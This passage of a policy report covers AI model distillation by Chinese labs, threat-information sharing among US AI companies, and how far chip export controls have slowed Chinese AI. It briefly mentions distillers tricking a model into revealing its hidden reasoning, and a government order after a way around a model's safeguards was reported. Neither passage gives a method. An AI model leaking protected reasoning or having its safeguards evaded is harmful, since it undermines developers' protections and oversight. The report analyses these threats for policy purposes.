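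Congress turned the 2014 policy into law with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite having the same initials. The act lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat without breaking antitrust law, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules.

Congress has let the act lapse once and has since renewed it only for short periods, which makes it hard for a company to rely on the act's protections when building an exchange with its competitors. The act expired during the autumn 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee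 responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

Renewal alone might not help much against distillation. The act protects information about a "cybersecurity threat", defined as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the data on it. The definition excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A distiller who pays with stolen cards or tricks Claude into revealing its encrypted reasoning arguably fits it, but one who opens an account in its own name, pays the full price and trains on the answers probably doesn't. Companies could therefore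 rely on the act to share signs of account fraud, but less safely to share the query patterns that reveal what a distiller is after. Just Security suggests using the renewal to add a safe harbour for specified AI security risks, which would remove the doubt.

### Customers' privacy

The evidence of a campaign consists of customers' queries, which in Anthropic's cases included passwords and other private data. US law generally restricts when companies that store or carry the public's communications can voluntarily give the contents to the government. There is an exception for companies protecting their own rights or property, but it is uncertain how these rules apply to chatbots. European customers have further rights under European data protection law.

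Companies can avoid much of the problem by sharing identifiers, such as card numbers, instead of conversations. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common while learning little else about each other's customers. Scrambling the card numbers alone would not be enough. A card number usually has 16 digits, and the first six to eight identify the bank, so a computer could try all the possibilities for one bank in minutes.

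Mistakes are harder to contain when companies share warnings. If three companies automatically ban anything that one of them flags, an honest developer wrongly flagged by one classifier loses access to all three and may never find out why. Banning a stolen card number could also block the card's owner from opening an account. It would be safer for each company to check its own traffic after a warning and ban an account only if that traffic confirms the suspicion. Acting independently would also make a boycott claim less likely to succeed.

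### Secret sources and insiders

Agencies may be unable to share what companies most want to know. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a lab was using certain accounts, and Anthropic closed only those accounts the next morning, the lab would have good reason to suspect an interception. This may be why the White House gave no source for its accusation against Moonshot.

Agencies can remove anything from a report that would reveal its source, but the list of addresses that remains may be too vague to justify a ban. They can also brief a few company employees who hold security clearances, but those employees may then be unable to tell the colleagues who run the detection software why an account is suspicious. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. The companies' ordinary security staff also cannot read the classified annex to the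 House committees' report.

Information can also leak from the companies. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets. An insider could tell a proxy service which signals expose its accounts, and the leak would do more damage if five companies were using the same signals. Defense One (2026) quotes a former homeland security official, now at Auburn University, who argues that counterintelligence needs rethinking because government alone no longer "holds the keys". Under NSPM-11, agencies may help companies vet their staff, which would reduce the risk but also reduce employees' privacy and perhaps make it harder for the companies to recruit abroad.

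### Accusations between competitors

If Commerce puts MiniMax on a list because of Anthropic's evidence, Anthropic has one less competitor for its coding customers. An agency may also repeat a company's claim in an advisory, which the company may then cite as confirmation. Officials could reduce this risk by recording whether they had their own evidence for each finding and disclosing that when they publish it.

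A report can also hurt an American competitor. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 offline after another company told officials about a way around the model's safeguards. A company may now hesitate to tell Commerce about a weakness in its own model. The 2015 act addresses this fear for cybersecurity by barring agencies from using what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities. Section 4(f) has no such bar, although Commerce licenses exports and would receive the reports.

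### Who is left out

Distillers look for the company with the weakest defences, so a warning that reaches only the largest companies may lead them to target others. The Forum plans a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Section 4(f) covers only American owners of closed models, which excludes French and Canadian developers. It also excludes American cloud companies that resell other companies' models, although they might see the fraudulent accounts first. However, the bill requires officials to consult other companies and to plan how allies could help.

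NSPM-11 directs the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings on foreign AI with allies. This would help allied governments, but their AI developers would depend on them to pass on the warnings. Sharing the findings more widely also means more people could leak them. One compromise would be to give the largest developers the raw identifiers and everyone else a simple service for checking whether an account looks suspicious. The number of checks would be limited so that a distiller could not use the service to test its own accounts.

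### How well sharing has worked in cybersecurity

Companies have shared warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) since the late 1990s, with mixed results. One of the better results came in 2012 and 2013, when attackers flooded banks' websites with traffic and the banks exchanged technical details through their own centre. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security sent the addresses of more than 160,000 infected computers to foreign governments, and the FBI told Congress that this had made the attacks less effective.

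Specific warnings to individual victims have also been useful. In 2023 CISA sent more than 1,200 of them to organisations whose networks showed early signs of ransomware, often after tips from security researchers. Some removed the intruders before any files were locked.

The automatic exchange that Homeland Security runs under the 2015 act has done much worse. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through it fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after a federal agency that had been a major contributor stopped sending data because of security concerns. An earlier audit found that few participants contributed and that the information often lacked the context needed to act on it. The act was in force throughout, so legal protection alone evidently doesn't make companies share.

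Research on commercial threat intelligence supports the case for pooling it. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading vendors' data on 22 hacking groups that both tracked. On average, only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators for a group appeared in both collections. Each vendor lacked nearly all of the other's indicators for these groups, and AI companies may lack just as much of what their competitors know about Moonshot.

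AI companies have some advantages over the members of a typical ISAC. Only a handful of them are large targets, and all of those have skilled staff, so a company that took information without giving any would be easy to notice. But a distiller can replace an account within hours, so a list of closed accounts soon becomes worthless, a problem the banks had to a lesser degree. The cybersecurity record therefore favours fast, specific warnings between a few companies over a large national database. The companies would not need a new law to test whether such warnings work. They could publish how many accounts they investigated after a tip and how many of those belonged to a distiller.

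## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China. How much they have delayed Chinese models is less certain, partly because Chinese developers would probably have had fewer chips than their American competitors even without them.

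### Who has the computing power

*Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate is based on customs records and production data, and includes the chips China makes itself.

China's share is smaller when estimated by who owns the chips instead of where they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland customers, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 and that their share was falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate supplied about a third of China's computing power.

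All such figures are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Individual sites are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses company disclosures and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

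### What Chinese factories can make

China could get around the chip controls by making its own chips, so the United States and its allies also restrict the equipment and memory it would need. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. It has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

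Memory is the tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Before the United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Its September 2026 analysis estimates Huawei's output for the year from the memory available:

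| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The top of Epoch's range is 6 per cent.

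About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese production should then grow quickly, but even in an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts assume that the equipment controls hold and that China doesn't develop its own advanced lithography before 2030.

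### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. This was roughly right for new licensed sales. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July.

It was no longer right a year later. Nvidia sold China an estimated 90,000 H200-generation chips in the quarter to October 2026, equal in computing power to 90,000 H100s. If Huawei spreads its production evenly over the year, it made the equivalent of 220,000 H100s in the same period. Nvidia would have supplied nearly 30 per cent of the two companies' combined total. Smuggled chips would raise Nvidia's share, and sales by other Chinese chipmakers would lower it.

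### How far behind the models are

CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, the same lag as in the British assessment. The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. V4 looked better in DeepSeek's own report than in CAISI's private testing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Private questions are the fairer test because a developer can't train on them. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls.

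On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap may have narrowed in 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the estimated lag depends heavily on how points are converted into time. In July, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, or about four months at 14 points a year.

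K3's release led to much bolder claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that US officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had caught up. China has caught up in only some skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 beats every other model at building web pages but solves only 39 per cent of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, where some American models solve close to 90 per cent.

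Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Such percentages can mislead because some popular rankings set their zero point arbitrarily. K3's lead over Fable 5 at building web pages, 1,679 points to 1,631, is also about 3 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 points from every score would raise that to nearly 8 per cent without any change in either model.

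### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese companies began to speak more openly about shortages in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that advanced computing power had become scarcer for all Chinese companies, whether they rented it or built it abroad. Tencent's next model might therefore take longer, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Tencent's capital spending had risen more than sixfold in a year, so money was not the obstacle. Alibaba said that its cloud growth would slow before recovering in 2028 and that it would train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

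Two smaller developers gave similar accounts through unnamed sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but delayed it partly because of better defences against distillation. The new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

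These statements are the most direct evidence that the controls are constraining Chinese companies, but they concern delays that have only just begun or may not happen. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate a chip shortage, either to excuse a late model or to try to persuade Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong. They also have a reason to play a shortage down, because admitting one can frighten investors. Tencent's statement is the most credible because its president made it publicly to shareholders.

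### Why cause is hard to establish

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. Chinese AI companies might well have bought fewer chips than American companies even without the controls, because they have much less money. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other countries are an imperfect comparison, but they show that access to chips isn't enough. The French company Mistral faced no export controls, yet its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored lower on Epoch's index than DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier.

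The rules have also changed too often to isolate the effect of any one of them, and a model released in July 2026 may have been developed with chips bought under several versions. Smuggled chips and offshore rentals make the effect harder to measure because they weaken the controls by an unknown amount.

Chinese policy also restricts imports. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022, and in 2025 and 2026 it discouraged or blocked chip purchases that Washington allowed. An H200 held in Hong Kong for lack of a Chinese permit adds to the shortage, but US export controls didn't cause that part of the shortage.

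Prices could help distinguish scarcity caused by the controls from growing demand. Growing demand for AI everywhere should make chips more expensive both inside and outside China, whereas controls that keep Chinese buyers out of the world market should raise prices inside China and lower them outside. EconoTimes reports that controlled chips have become more expensive in China. The cost of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell by 7 per cent after the end of October, according to an index cited by The Business Times. We would expect this pattern if the controls were binding, although a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

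If the November rule works, Moonshot's 2027 releases should be delayed more than DeepSeek's, because Moonshot says it depends on computing power abroad, while DeepSeek has moved some of its work to Huawei chips.

### How long a lag should the chip gap produce?

A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a developer's results depend on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, both sides know the same methods, and efficiency improves *k*-fold each year. If the leader has *R* times the computing power, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when

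*kᵗ* = *R*, so *t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*k*).

With *R* = 10 and *k* = 3, the lag is 2.1 years. A *k* of 3 is reasonable because Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Epoch's shares of 72 and 10 per cent make *R* about 7.2, which gives a lag of 1.8 years.

The measured lag of about eight months is far shorter. A lag that short would require an *R* near 2, or a *k* of about 19 with the current *R* (32 if *R* were 10).

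Much of this mismatch comes from the model itself, which assumes that the follower never buys another chip. In fact both sides keep buying. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both sides' computing power grows *g*-fold a year, the follower catches up with the leader's old level sooner:

*t* = ln(*R*) / (ln(*k*) + ln(*g*)).

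| Ratio *R* | Lag with fixed computing power (*k* = 3) | Lag with growing computing power (*k* = 3, *g* = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (by location, October 2026) | 22 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 14 months |
| 14 (five largest US owners against China, end of 2025) | 29 months | 16 months |

At the current ratio, the better version predicts a lag of twelve months. An eight-month lag would require *R* to be about 3.8, which is what it would be if Chinese developers had nearly twice the computing power that Epoch finds in China.

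Renting abroad could not plausibly supply all of that. Chinese companies would need another 9 per cent of the world's total, half of everything outside China and the United States. The three rentals described earlier, in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia, come to less than 1 per cent. Smuggling doesn't explain the mismatch either if Epoch's figure for China already includes smuggled chips, as it seems to.

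Distillation could explain part of it, because it gives a developer some of the results of computation that others have already done. Published research could have a similar effect. The model already assumes that both sides know the same methods, but a follower can also avoid experiments that have failed elsewhere. Cunningham (2026) writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. If it takes a fifth, a developer that could skip 60 per cent of the remaining work would need only about half the total.

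Efficiency may also be improving faster than threefold a year. Cunningham estimates that K3's pretraining took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about one-twentieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, yet K3 scored higher a year later. But Grok 4 may have been inefficient. Epoch speculatively estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, took less than three times as much computation as K3.

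National totals are a crude measure of *R*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so the ratio between Anthropic's chips and Moonshot's could be well above or below seven.

The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for explaining the lag. It implies that even large changes in the number of chips China has would change the lag by three months at most. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, removing them would lengthen the lag by ln(1.5) / ln(7.5) years, or about two and a half months. Adding the 879,000 licensed chips to the equivalent of about 2 million H100s that China had at the end of 2025 would shorten it by about two months.

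### The case for tighter controls

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) wants to keep the controls and not license H200s. Its *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows, and calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's forecasts broadly support this, though CFR is more pessimistic about Huawei. CFR writes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, whereas by Epoch's figures a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's output for 2026. The delays at Tencent and Z.AI are also evidence for CFR's view, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months.

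Cunningham replies that the controls increasingly affect the cost and design of Chinese models more than whether developers can build them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible, though outsiders can't verify it and the model is well below the frontier. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a pretraining run the size of K3's in about 49 days, compared with five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make roughly 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one such cluster is feasible. But a developer whose runs take seven weeks can try far fewer ideas in a year than one whose runs take five days.

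### Do the controls strengthen Huawei?

Jensen Huang mainly objects that the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to improve. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* defends this view by pointing to Huawei's large systems, which link thousands of weaker chips with fast optical connections. A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own chips.

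The strongest evidence for Huang's view is in software. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Demanding customers help chipmakers fix bugs, and Alibaba, which has decided to train its next model on Chinese chips, will be such a customer.

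The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, agrees with opponents of the H200 sales that production limits Huawei more than demand does, and Epoch's figures on memory support this. IFP adds that Beijing would guarantee Chinese chipmakers buyers anyway, which the blocked H200s support. Liao's point about large systems doesn't overcome the limit on production, because linking chips together doesn't create more of them. Chip controls probably speed up Huawei's software development, but while the equipment and memory controls hold, better software can't make up for most of the missing chips.

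### The best model or the widest use

Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, argued in May 2025 that Chinese models were closing the gap but that America's real advantage was in computing power (cited in Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). The reasoning is that a company can gather enough chips for one good model, but needs more chips for every additional customer. A chip shortage would therefore lower benchmark scores less than it would limit how many offices and factories can run AI agents all day. Alibaba's slower cloud growth fits this prediction.

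Tencent's experience so far suggests the opposite. Lau said that Chinese chips were fully sufficient to run its models but that training would suffer. The company plans to offer its assistant to all 1.4 billion users of WeChat, its messaging app, using a small model that is cheap to run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* likewise reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are only beginning to train them.

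In Cunningham's comparison, three to five Huawei Ascend chips can replace one Nvidia GB300 for generating answers, while training takes eight to ten. The gap is smaller for generating answers because that depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham thinks these could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current traffic.

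Heim's argument may still prove right. Tencent's assistant answers short requests from ordinary users, but an agent that works for hours on a software project generates far more text, and Huawei's memory supply would limit how many such agents China could run.

### Rivalry and cooperation on safety

Some critics care more about how the controls affect US-China relations than about whether they work. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (January 2025) that trying to contain China encourages both sides to rush and makes shared dangers harder to manage. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both governments voicing concern about AI's risks while continuing to race. Each new control also becomes something to bargain over. A Counterpoint Research analyst cited by EconoTimes thought China might respond to the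 November rule through rare earths, and companies were watching Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in December.

The chip controls have not ruled out cooperation on AI. While they were in force and expanding, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of the controls can also argue that a longer lead gives American developers more time to test a dangerous model before a competitor matches it, but this helps only if developers use the time for testing, which no export rule requires. The critics have a stronger case about agreements that would limit AI development itself, since Beijing has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve an American lead.
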